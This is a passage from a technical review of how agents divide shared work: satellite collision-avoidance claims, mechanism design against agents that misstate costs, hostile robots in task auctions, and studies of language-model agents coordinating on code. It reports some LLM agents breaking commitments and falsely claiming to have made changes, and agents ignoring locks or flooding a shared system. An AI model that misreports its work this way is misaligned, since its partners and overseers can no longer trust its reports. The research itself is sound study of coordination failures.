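An operator can also submit a ranked list of candidate-definitive trajectories, and the hub accepts the highest-ranked one that passes.

The designers first expected everyone to use the candidate-definitive type, so that the hub's records would contain only safe trajectories. Hejduk and colleagues give two reasons why the designers changed their minds. Some satellites cannot manoeuvre, and the hub has to accept their trajectories even if they conflict with ones it has already approved. Solar activity also changes the drag on satellites in low orbits, so an approved trajectory can become dangerous without anyone planning a manoeuvre.

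When that happens, a first-come-first-served rule requires whoever submits next to move. Suppose one fleet updates its trajectories every hour and another once a day, and drag brings two of their satellites onto a dangerous course at a random time. The hourly fleet will submit next about 98% of the time, and the hub will reject its update, so it will have to move. An operator could therefore avoid manoeuvres by updating less often, which would leave everyone with older information. The hub could require updates at fixed intervals, but then tiny differences in timing would decide who moves. The rule doesn't consider which satellite could move more easily in either case.

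A central authority could weigh such factors, but it would need detailed rules and information about every satellite. Hejduk and colleagues doubt that operators would disclose that much, or that countries would accept one set of rules. Even a widely accepted principle, that a satellite passing through another fleet should be the one to move, has exceptions. SpaceX and OneWeb, another satellite operator, have made their own arrangements for OneWeb satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits. Operators might revise such arrangements every day during busy periods. A central authority would have to keep up with these changes, and it could not force operators to obey its decisions.

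### Claiming or refusing a manoeuvre

The final design leaves the decision to the operators. When the hub finds a risky conjunction, it adds it to a shared list on which each operator can take one of three positions:

- None, the default, means that the operator has not taken a position. If time is running out, the other operator can see this and claim the manoeuvre.
- Claimed means that the operator will move and will soon submit a new trajectory. The other should stay on its published course until the satellites have passed each other.
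- Refused means that the operator will not move. The satellite may have no thrusters or a fault, the warning may have come too late, or the risk may be below the operator's own limit. Some operators may share their trajectories but take no part in avoidance.

The hub marks the conjunction as resolved only once the claimant submits a trajectory that removes the danger without creating another. If the risk rises again, the hub reopens the entry.

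An explicit claim works better than a fixed rule when one operator can't act. If a rule assigned the manoeuvre to an operator whose ground station had failed, the second operator might wait for a move that never came. With the list, the second operator can see that nobody has claimed the conjunction and move its own satellite. The hub also keeps one record for both operators, which avoids the kind of disagreement that Starling's separate plans produced.

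But the scheme can give operators a reason to wait. If one operator must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours before the closest approach and the other only 12 hours before, the second can stay silent until the first has to act. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to licensing authorities to set guidelines for sharing the burden fairly. An operator could also avoid moving its satellite by falsely reporting a fault, which the hub cannot check because it has no access to the satellite.

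The designers rely on an audit trail to discourage operators from repeatedly leaving others to move. The hub keeps a history of how operators responded to each serious conjunction, and Newman and Hejduk say the plan is to make it public. Licensing authorities can then check whether the operators they license follow the rules, and other operators can complain to those authorities. An audit can expose an offender only after the event, so safety during the conjunction itself depends on at least one operator being able and willing to move.

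### The flight test and a satellite that shared nothing

To test the system cautiously, the designers planned to set its risk threshold far below the usual collision probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so that harmless encounters would trigger it. People would monitor the system, with switches to stop it, and would handle any dangerous conjunction by hand. The test was due to start in January 2024, but frequent reboots on one Starling satellite delayed it by about five months.

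NASA later announced that Starling had used the screening service to accept responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre autonomously. Under the usual arrangement between the two fleets, SpaceX moves its satellite. During its primary mission, the swarm had not managed to carry out a manoeuvre that it had planned itself.

The announcement doesn't give the number of trials or the screening times, and it describes one satellite accepting the job, with no dispute over who should move. In its revised overview, NASA calls the event a "conjunction simulation test". The result supports the basic sequence of claiming the job and then moving, but it provides little evidence about what happens when both operators wait, both refuse or the hub goes offline.

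SpaceX has since extended the screening service with its own tracking system, which it described in January 2026 in *Stargaze: SpaceX's Space Situational Awareness System*. The system uses the nearly 30,000 star trackers on its satellites, cameras that normally determine which way a satellite is pointing. These cameras detect other objects about 30 million times a day, and the system uses the detections to estimate orbits and, within minutes, warn of close approaches. More than a dozen operators were testing the service at the time.

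SpaceX also described an incident from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 m from a satellite whose operator did not share its planned trajectory. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred, cutting the expected distance to about 60 m. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. Screening every eight hours might have missed the change. If the other satellite moved at a random point in the cycle, there was a three-in-eight chance that no screening would run in the remaining five hours.

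This account comes from SpaceX, which wants other operators to join its service and gives no figures on how often Stargaze misses a manoeuvre or raises a false alarm. The incident still shows a limit of the scheme tested with Starling, because a shared list of claims can't settle who moves if one operator never submits its plans. The Starlink satellite had to treat the other as an obstacle that might move again. With about four hours left, a second unannounced manoeuvre could have undone the first correction.

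### How much autonomy is safe in a crowded orbit

Newman and Hejduk argue that true autonomy is incompatible with spacecraft operations. They object mainly to fleets that decide using only their own information. They don't demand that a person approve every manoeuvre, and Newman told NASA that a fully automated system would be ideal where operators have different standards for collision risk.

The two satellites that both climbed 1 km support this view. Better software on either satellite would not have helped, because neither had information about the other's planned manoeuvre. Stargaze complicates the argument, since the warning came from SpaceX's own fleet. An operator with thousands of cameras in orbit can replace some of the information that others fail to share. But the cameras can detect a manoeuvre only after it has begun. SpaceX says operators are the most reliable source for their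 own satellites' trajectories, and it publishes Starlink trajectories every hour.

The argument is weaker where satellites don't need to coordinate with other operators. Starling's satellites could divide GPS signals among themselves without telling anyone else, and a swarm in deep space may be too far from Earth to wait for a reply, and so isolated that it doesn't need one. In low Earth orbit, satellites need outside information, so losing contact is more dangerous. A satellite that can't reach the hub remains predictable if it keeps to its last published trajectory, and the other operator can steer around it. If both satellites in a conjunction are out of contact, neither can claim the manoeuvre or learn whether the other will move. Only a rule that both operators had loaded beforehand could then determine which satellite should move.

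## When agents misstate their costs

An operator that wants to avoid moving its satellite can update its trajectory less often or report a fault that nobody can check. Agents that trade tasks or bid for them can mislead each other in similar ways, because the others usually learn an agent's tasks and costs only from the agent itself. Whether an agent gains by lying depends on the rules for dividing the work and paying for it, so designers can sometimes choose rules under which an agent does best by telling the truth. Such rules influence only agents that respond to incentives, so designers need other defences against a robot that has a broken sensor or is under an attacker's control.

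### Hiding tasks and inventing them

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, study agents that each arrive with their own tasks and may exchange them before starting. A task-oriented domain consists of the possible tasks, the agents, and a cost function c that gives the cost to a single agent of doing any set of tasks. Every agent could do its own tasks alone, so it accepts a deal only if it loses nothing by it:

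gain = c(its original tasks) − c(the tasks it does under the deal)

The agents choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, which favours deals that help both. If several deals tie, they toss a coin.

Suppose delivery robots A and B start at a post office and must return to it. Each has a letter for a near village, 1 km along one road, and a letter for a far village, 2 km along another. If each delivers its own letters, each travels 6 km. If one robot takes both letters for the near village and the other takes both for the far village, they travel 2 km and 4 km. They toss a coin for the shorter trip, so each travels 3 km on average.

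A can do better by hiding its letter for the near village. It then appears to need only a 4 km trip, so it would seem to gain nothing by going to the far village. In the only deal that seems to help both robots, A goes to the near village and B goes to the far one. A travels 2 km and delivers the hidden letter there.

A can do just as well by inventing a task, called a phantom task. A claims to have a third letter, for a hamlet 3 km beyond the near village. B won't agree to go there, because the 8 km trip is longer than its original 6 km. A therefore gets the near road, turns back at the village and again travels 2 km. B can't tell that A never went to the hamlet.

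Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is a lottery in which one agent does everything and the other does nothing. The agents weight the lottery so that both expect the same gain. In this example, neither lie pays any longer:

| What A declares | A's chance of doing everything | Distance A should really expect |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1/2 | 3 km |
| No letter for the near village | 1/3 | 3.3 km |
| An extra letter for the hamlet | 3/4 | 4.5 km |

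Hiding the letter backfires because A still has to deliver it when B does everything else. Inventing a letter makes A's original workload look larger, so A has to accept a larger share of the work. A also runs a one-in-four risk that B wins the job and asks for a letter A doesn't have.

A decoy is a fake task that the agent can produce on demand, for example by quickly writing a letter. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, A's own delivery round costs 6, B's costs 4, and a combined round costs 7. If both agents are honest, a lottery to decide who does the combined round gives each an expected gain of 1.5. A then adds a decoy letter for an address that its own route already passes. Its own round still costs 6, but the combined round follows different roads, so the decoy raises its apparent cost to 9. A's chance of having to do the combined round falls from 64% to 61%, and if A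 is chosen, it skips the decoy. A's expected gain rises to 1.72, while B's falls to 0.5.

Which lies pay under the lottery depends on how costs combine:

| Type of domain | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive: doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately | Never pays | Doesn't pay if the penalty for discovery is high enough | Can pay |
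| Concave: an extra task never costs more to an agent that already has more tasks | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Modular: the combined cost is the sum of the separate costs, with shared tasks counted once | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

Postal rounds are subadditive, and also concave if the roads form no loops. Sending faxes is modular because the price of each connection doesn't depend on which other faxes the agent sends. If the agents agree on fixed splits instead of a lottery, hiding a task can benefit an agent in all three types. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* extends the lottery results to larger groups.

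Agents can still use decoys when they don't know each other's tasks. In a subadditive domain, an agent that knows only that its own tasks cost more than the other's can construct a decoy that may help it and never hurts it. The lottery also has a drawback, since one delivery robot travels 6 km while the other stands idle, whereas splitting the deliveries would have limited the longest trip to 4 km.

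The example of robots 1 and 2 on a line doesn't fit this scheme. The robots start at different points, so they have different costs for the same task. They also don't return to where they started, so combining tasks can cost more than doing them separately. Robot 1's cost is 4 for x and 5 for y, but 13 for both.

### Payments that make honesty pay

If money can change hands, a buyer can make honesty the best policy for these robots too. Suppose the buyer wants x and y done, and the robots belong to different firms. Robot 1 is at 0, robot 2 is at 9, x is at 4 and y is at −5. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) method, which takes its name from three economists, chooses the split with the lowest reported total cost and pays each robot as follows:

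payment = lowest total cost if the robot were absent − the other robots' cost in the chosen split

The best split sends robot 1 to y and robot 2 to x, at a cost of 5 each. Without robot 1, robot 2 would do both tasks for 14, so robot 1 receives 14 − 5 = 9. Without robot 2, robot 1 would do both for 13, so robot 2 receives 13 − 5 = 8.

Robot 1's own report doesn't appear in the formula for its payment. By lying, it can only change which split the buyer chooses:

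| Split | Payment to robot 1 | Its true cost | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes x, robot 2 takes y | 14 − 14 = 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Robot 1 takes y, robot 2 takes x | 14 − 5 = 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Robot 1 takes both | 14 − 0 = 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Robot 2 takes both | 14 − 14 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, robot 1's profit is 14 minus the true total cost of the split, so robot 1 earns most from the cheapest split, which the buyer chooses if robot 1 is honest. If robot 1 claimed that y alone would cost it 10, the buyer would give it both tasks and its profit would fall from 4 to 1. Robot 2's profits, in the same order, are −5, 3, 0 and −1, so it also does best with the cheapest split. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) gives the general proof, which holds whatever the other agents report. A set of rules under which no agent can gain by misstating its costs is called a truthful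 mechanism.

The buyer pays 17 for work that costs 10, but paying each robot only what it bids would give both a reason to inflate their bids. If robot 2 bid honestly, robot 1 could bid almost 9 to visit y and still win, so robot 1's firm would have a reason to spend money finding out robot 2's costs.

The method also needs the best split, which is hard to compute for large teams. Nisan and Ronen warn that using an approximate answer usually makes lying profitable again. For example, in a sequential auction with VCG payments, honest bids give robot 1 both tasks, a payment of 14 and a profit of 1. If robot 1 claims that x is 6 away instead of 4, robot 2 wins x, robot 1 wins only y, and robot 1's profit rises to 4. This lie also happens to help the team, but a buyer can't count on that.

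### Accomplices and false names

VCG payments protect against a robot that lies alone, but firms can still gain by lying together. Suppose the two firms agree that each will overstate its cost of doing both tasks by 20. The chosen split stays the same, but each lie raises the other firm's payment. The payments become 34 − 5 = 29 and 33 − 5 = 28, so the buyer pays 57 for the same work. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) give examples in which colluding bidders make the outcome much worse for the buyer under VCG payments but not under rules that pay each bidder its own bid.

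*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) models auctions that sell goods and finds that collusion substantially reduces the total benefit to the participants only when the coalition is large. This is somewhat reassuring about such auctions, but total benefit is different from the price the buyer pays, and in a market of two robots, an agreement between them includes every bidder.

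A firm without an accomplice can invent one by entering a single robot as two. Suppose robot 1's firm does this. The first entry offers only to do y, at a cost of 5, and the second claims to be at x already, at a cost of 0. They win both tasks. Without the first entry, the cheapest option would cost 14, so the buyer pays 14 for that entry. Without the second, robot 2 would do x for 5, so the buyer pays 5 for that one, which brings the total to 19. Robot 1 then does all the work itself, travels 13, and earns 19 − 13 = 6 instead of 4. The work uses 3 more units of travel than necessary.

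The same trick works for bidders who want to buy. In an example from *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, a rival offers 5 for two goods together. A bidder who wins the pair under one name pays 5. If the bidder instead bids 4 for each good under a separate name, each name pays 5 − 4 = 1, for a total of 2. The paper proves that such bids can't benefit the bidder if all the other bidders' combined value for the goods has diminishing returns.

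Auction rules that resist false names in every case can sacrifice much of the possible benefit. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case benefit from any such auction of m goods is at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible, or 18% for ten goods. An operator can avoid this loss by registering every robot before the auction and accepting bids only from registered machines. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have found that multi-robot task allocation lacks this kind of authentication.

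### Finishing as soon as possible

VCG payments make honest reporting compatible with minimizing total cost, the MinSum goal. Nisan and Ronen asked how well truthful mechanisms can achieve the MinMax goal, which is for n machines to finish a list of tasks as soon as possible. The time each machine needs for each task is its private information, and each machine acts to maximize its payment minus the time it spends working.

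The MinWork mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it, and pays that machine an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. Machines can't gain by misreporting their times, but the mechanism can overload one of them. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and the first machine needs 60 minutes for any task while the others need 61. MinWork gives all ten tasks to the first machine, which takes 10 hours. If each machine did one task, they would finish in 61 minutes.

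With n machines, MinWork takes at most n times as long as the best possible allocation. Let W be the sum of the shortest times for each task. Under MinWork, no machine works longer than W. Under any allocation, the machines together work at least W, so at least one works for W/n or longer.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than n times the shortest possible, where n is the number of machines, but they could prove only that none can guarantee less than twice the shortest. For example, if two machines each need an hour for any of four tasks, a mechanism might give two tasks to each. Suppose the first machine then becomes almost instantaneous at its own two tasks and very slightly slower at the other two. The prices it faces depend only on the second machine's report, so they don't change, and its current tasks become even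 more profitable compared with the alternatives. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep the same allocation. The second machine still works for two hours, although the team could finish in about one if the first machine took over one of the second's tasks.

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, closed the gap between 2 and n. Their argument has five main steps:

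1. Consider tasks that only two machines can do in a reasonable time. For each task, the mechanism has a threshold that depends on the other reported times, and one of the two machines gets the task if its own reported time is below the threshold.
2. With enough such tasks, there is always some central machine that shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines. Each of those machines needs about the same time, z, for its shared task, and the central machine's thresholds add up to at least about (n − 1)z.
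3. The tasks can be chosen so that the central machine gets all of them at once when its times are just below the thresholds. This is hard to prove, because a machine that would win each task separately might not win them all together.
4. The central machine then works for about (n − 1)z, while the others could have done the same tasks side by side in z.
5. Adding a task of length z that only the central machine can do raises its time to nz. The best possible time is still about z.

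The limit holds even for a mechanism with unlimited computing power, so it comes from the need for honesty alone. But it describes the worst case. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a result that VCG's ratio grows only about as fast as log n / log log n when times are random and meet certain symmetry conditions. They also note that the difficulty disappears if the machines differ only in overall speed. Robots rarely differ only in speed, since each is close to different tasks.

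A mechanism that makes random choices can roughly halve the worst case. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) proved in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* that with m machines, no randomized mechanism can guarantee an expected finishing time below (m + 1)/2 times the shortest possible, even if honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average. An existing mechanism guarantees at most (m + 5)/2 times the shortest possible. For ten machines, the best achievable guarantee is therefore between 5.5 and 7.5 times, compared with 10 times without randomness.

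Paying after the work is done can remove the loss. Nisan and Ronen describe a mechanism that bases payments on exactly how long each task took. A machine can still work slowly on purpose, but it can't finish sooner than its top speed allows. This mechanism achieves the best finishing time, although computing the allocation takes exponential time. It also needs reliable records of the work, which an operator may not have until contact is restored.

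### Robots that win tasks and don't do them

Payments have no effect on a robot that reports a distance of zero because its sensor is broken, or on one whose controller wants the mission to fail. Teams that use consensus auctions are especially vulnerable to false bids because their members accept each other's bids without checking them. Suppose each task earns 20 and an honest bid is 20 minus the distance travelled. Robot 2 bids 1,000 on each of tasks x and y, then stays where it is. Robot 1 records robot 2 as the winner of both and stops bidding. The robots' records match and assign each task to exactly one robot, but neither task will get done.

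The ordinary rules make a false claim hard to remove. In the version of the single-task consensus auction that Lott and Honary tested, a release message can't erase a stronger competing claim. This prevents old messages from canceling valid awards, but it also protects false ones.

Robots could reject any bid above 20, since no honest robot can bid more than the reward. Robot 2 could still claim to be at x and bid 20 for it. If robot 1 also checked that robot 2's bids fitted a single position, robot 2 could bid at most 11 for y after x, because y is 9 away from x, and robot 1 would win y with 15. This check would limit the damage to one task, but robot 1 still couldn't tell whether robot 2 was really at x.

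*Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) considers fleets in which insiders lie about their locations, attract requests and then don't serve them. If the fleet keeps reassigning requests, the insiders can also make honest vehicles change direction repeatedly. An insider may appear to be working on a request, so the fleet can't easily tell how much useful work it is doing, but it can still count the requests that are waiting or have expired.

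A hostile agent can also prevent agreement by continuing to bid on tasks it has already lost. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (2014) found this problem using Alloy, a tool that searches small cases of a design for counterexamples, to check whether agents settle on the winners within the expected number of messages.

Researchers have proposed several defences, each of which depends on something the attacker can't control:

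- **Monitoring.** Aziz and colleagues describe auctions in which the auctioneer checks whether the winner completes its task. This gives some protection against breakdowns, at the cost of the time lost before the auctioneer gives up on a winner. A hostile robot will win the next auction as well unless the team excludes it. Leases have the same weakness, because a robot that does no work can still renew its claim.
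- **Spare robots.** *Robust Multi-Agent Task Assignment in Failure-Prone and Adversarial Environments* (2020) looks for assignments that still achieve enough after an attacker, who knows the whole plan, disables up to a fixed number of agents. If one robot is enough for a task and every task is essential, surviving two losses takes three robots per task, or 30 robots for ten tasks. The method assumes that the operator knows the maximum number of losses and that the remaining robots are honest.
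- **Trust estimates.** *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combines estimates of which robots to trust with planning ahead, as a defence against false locations. It points out that earlier methods for coping with failures don't directly address robots that falsify the information behind the assignments. To estimate trust, a team needs some evidence besides a robot's own report, and a threshold that is too strict will exclude honest robots with poor positioning.

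### Paying to withdraw

An honest agent can also leave a task undone because it finds a better one. In the Contract Net, bids are binding, so an agent offered a valuable new job has to refuse it or break its commitment. Zlotkin and Rosenschein likewise assume that someone outside the negotiation can enforce the deal. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) say it is often impractical for a contract to list every event that would release an agent from its commitment.

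They propose a leveled commitment contract instead, in which either side can withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. In the earlier example of two firms that both need x and y done, if robot 2's firm cancels its trip to x after robot 1 has driven to y, it saves 5 but costs robot 1's firm another 9. A penalty of 9 covers that loss and makes it pointless to cancel just to save fuel. If a job worth 20 after expenses turns up and robot 2 can't do both, its firm can still cancel the trip and take the new job. It then gains 20 + 5 − 9 = 16, and robot 1's firm loses nothing.

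The penalty gives both sides a reason to wait, as Sandholm and Lesser (2002), in *Leveled-Commitment Contracting*, explain. If the other side withdraws first, an agent goes free and collects the penalty instead of paying it. Suppose both firms decide at the same moment, penalties cancel out if both withdraw, and one firm expects the other to withdraw with probability q. If leaving the contract is worth v to the first firm before any penalty, it should withdraw only when

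v > 9 / (1 − q).

If there is a 30% chance that the other side will withdraw, the threshold rises from 9 to about 12.9, so a firm with an offer worth 11 would stay in the contract even though its gain from leaving would exceed the other side's loss. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts*, by Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, gives methods for calculating such inflated thresholds from the contract price and the penalties.

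In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser show that the option to withdraw from a contract can raise every party's expected gains, even when agents wait in this way. They also find cases in which no binding contract would be worthwhile for both sides, but one that allows withdrawal for a penalty would be.

A penalty deters withdrawal only if someone can collect it. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies bidders who enter under several names and drop some of them after seeing the allocation and the payments. Nobody can collect a penalty from an abandoned name that has no money, so the buyer would need to take a deposit from every name before bidding starts. Robots that will be out of contact need the same precaution, because nobody can demand payment from their owners until contact resumes.

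## When language-model agents share out common work

In a Contract Net or a consensus auction, programmers decide in advance what every message means. An award gives a task to one agent, and the rules specify when one bid replaces another. Language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions and write messages, usually coordinate in ordinary prose. If one of them writes "I'll handle the login page", the message could be a claim, a suggestion or a report of work already under way. No rule specifies whether the others must reply, how long the claim lasts, or which agent gives way if two write the same thing.

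Most of the evidence comes from software projects, because several agents can work on the same code and researchers can test whether the combined result works.

### Promises in plain language

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could message each other at any time, and the researchers then merged the two copies. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Messaging made the agents less likely to edit the same lines in incompatible ways, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. A pair could agree on who would edit which lines without ever discussing what values the code should use.

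The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its plan, but the other worked as if the plan didn't exist. In 32%, the agents broke their commitments or made ones that nobody could check. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner had no access to the first agent's copy, so it couldn't have found out. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example because one never answered a direct question.

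In a small test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Those agents knew they were teammates. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that receive separate requests from different people and may not know about each other. Some pairs of requests are complementary, meaning that the two pieces of code have to fit together, as when one produces data that the other reads. Others are contradictory, meaning that the two obvious solutions clash, although one careful solution can satisfy both. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic:

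| Arrangement | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, free to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

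Letting agents send messages recovered little of the lost performance. Agents left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21–23% before making their first edit, mainly because they checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory requests, but some of those runs still failed. In some of the failed runs, each agent left the merging to the other, which made it an orphaned task.

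Results were much better when each agent also received the other's request. The agents then named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about contradictory requests. Runs succeeded 61% of the time with a named owner and 29% without one. The agents chose whether to name an owner, so part of this difference may come from easier tasks. Taking turns also worked well, but in a group of 100 each agent would have to wait for 99 others.

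*AECP* (2026) proposes a protocol to address broken promises. It records what each agent has committed to and checks that agent's code against the record.

### Locks and leases

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried a stricter system. Agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from claiming the same one. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without holding one. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

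The company then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected any change based on an outdated copy of the file. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Giving the agents separate roles solved most of the problems. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with each other. In one run of about a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser.

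A lease would deal with forgotten locks because it expires by itself. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) tested leases with 32 simulated agents, which followed fixed rules instead of using a language model.

| What the agents used | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 2.33 |
| Leases | 64% | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

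Leases alone did little to prevent repeated work, because an agent could lease a task that another had already finished. Sarkar's leases are also voluntary, and the trouble with locks suggests that language-model agents would sometimes ignore them.

### Searching together and building together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with teams of the company's Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions and a shared forum, and each had its own virtual computer. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

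With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces), or about 10 flaws per million. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. The independent agents had to search within the core code, while roughly half of the team's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient, so the team's advantage may have come from its freedom to look elsewhere rather than from coordination. The methods complement each other, since they had only 12 findings in common. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

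In this search, a flaw that one agent missed did not harm the others' work. Building a game is harder to share because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some teams could organise themselves freely, some had a list of roles to fill, and some had one agent as chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

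The models differed in how they shared the code. To change the common version, an agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect once somebody merges it.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, and a smaller share in larger teams | Agents edited the same files, often with conflicting changes |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents kept largely to their own files |
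| Sonnet 5 | Most | Agents contributed to one another's files |

In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mainly by hardly working together, though a count of merged changes alone would make them look like good collaborators. Working apart is a sensible way to divide separate jobs, but it doesn't settle how the parts of a game should fit together.

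### Why copies of a model choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another team of agents to make something impressive, with each agent having its own project, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate.

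A language model turns its input into probabilities for what to write next. Agents with the same model, instructions and information draw from the same probabilities, so if one option is much more likely than the rest, most of them choose it. If the options have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, two independent copies choose the same one with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

With ten equally likely options, this is 10%. If one option has a probability of 80%, the figure is at least 64%, however many other options there are.

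Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the effect with questions that have many valid answers, such as naming a city. They compared 16 models with human volunteers. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, and two people did so 31% of the time. When rewarded for differing, two copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with only 3.5% for two people. Two agents choosing at random from four options would match about as often as the copies did when rewarded for differing.

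The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but copies that reason alike may well settle on the same one. Telling them whether they faced a copy made little difference on average. Their answers matched less often when they first listed many answers and picked one at random, or when they faced a different model.

Many rules for sharing work rely on differences between agents. "Take the task that suits you best" separates robots that start in different places, but copies of one language model with the same instructions may all pick the same task. If they notice the clash and all switch to their second choice, they may clash again. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found this weakness in games that reward different choices, where copies had nothing to break the tie. Shared mistakes also weaken checking by other agents. Three independent reviewers who each miss a fault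 20% of the time would all miss it 0.8% of the time, but three that always make the same mistakes would all miss it 20% of the time.

Identical reasoning helped the Starling satellites because each had its own name in the swarm's plan, and therefore its own share of the work. Language-model agents can use labels in the same way. If an operator numbers 30 agents and 30 tasks, and each agent takes the task with its own number, they cover every task without sending a message. If each agent instead picks a task at random, they leave about 11 tasks undone on average (30 × (29/30)³⁰).

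Agents that make similar choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes the general danger. Agents that choose independently at random produce a predictable load, but agents that reason alike from the same history tend to move together. Suppose N agents each use a link with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The variance of the number of users is then

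N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

If each of 100 agents uses a link with probability 0.5, the average number of users is 50, whatever the correlation between the agents' choices. If they choose independently, the standard deviation is 5, so a link with room for 60 users rarely overloads. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16.5, and overloads become common.

### Facts that only one agent knows

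Copies of a model can also fail when they hold different information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these should have led the group to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups often fail in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows.

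Telling agents to trust each other more would not be a safe remedy. In a separate test, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well agents pool information to allocate tasks. A leader and two workers divide ten tasks, for example on a camping trip. Each agent knows its own resources and only some of the shared ones. They talk for up to six rounds, and the leader makes the final decision. The score is the allocation's value as a percentage of the best possible value, or zero if the allocation needs more resources than the team has.

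In the centralised baseline, one agent receives all the information and decides alone in a single round. Another test gives the agents the full information and lets them discuss it.

| Model | Discussion, partial information | One agent, full information | Discussion, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

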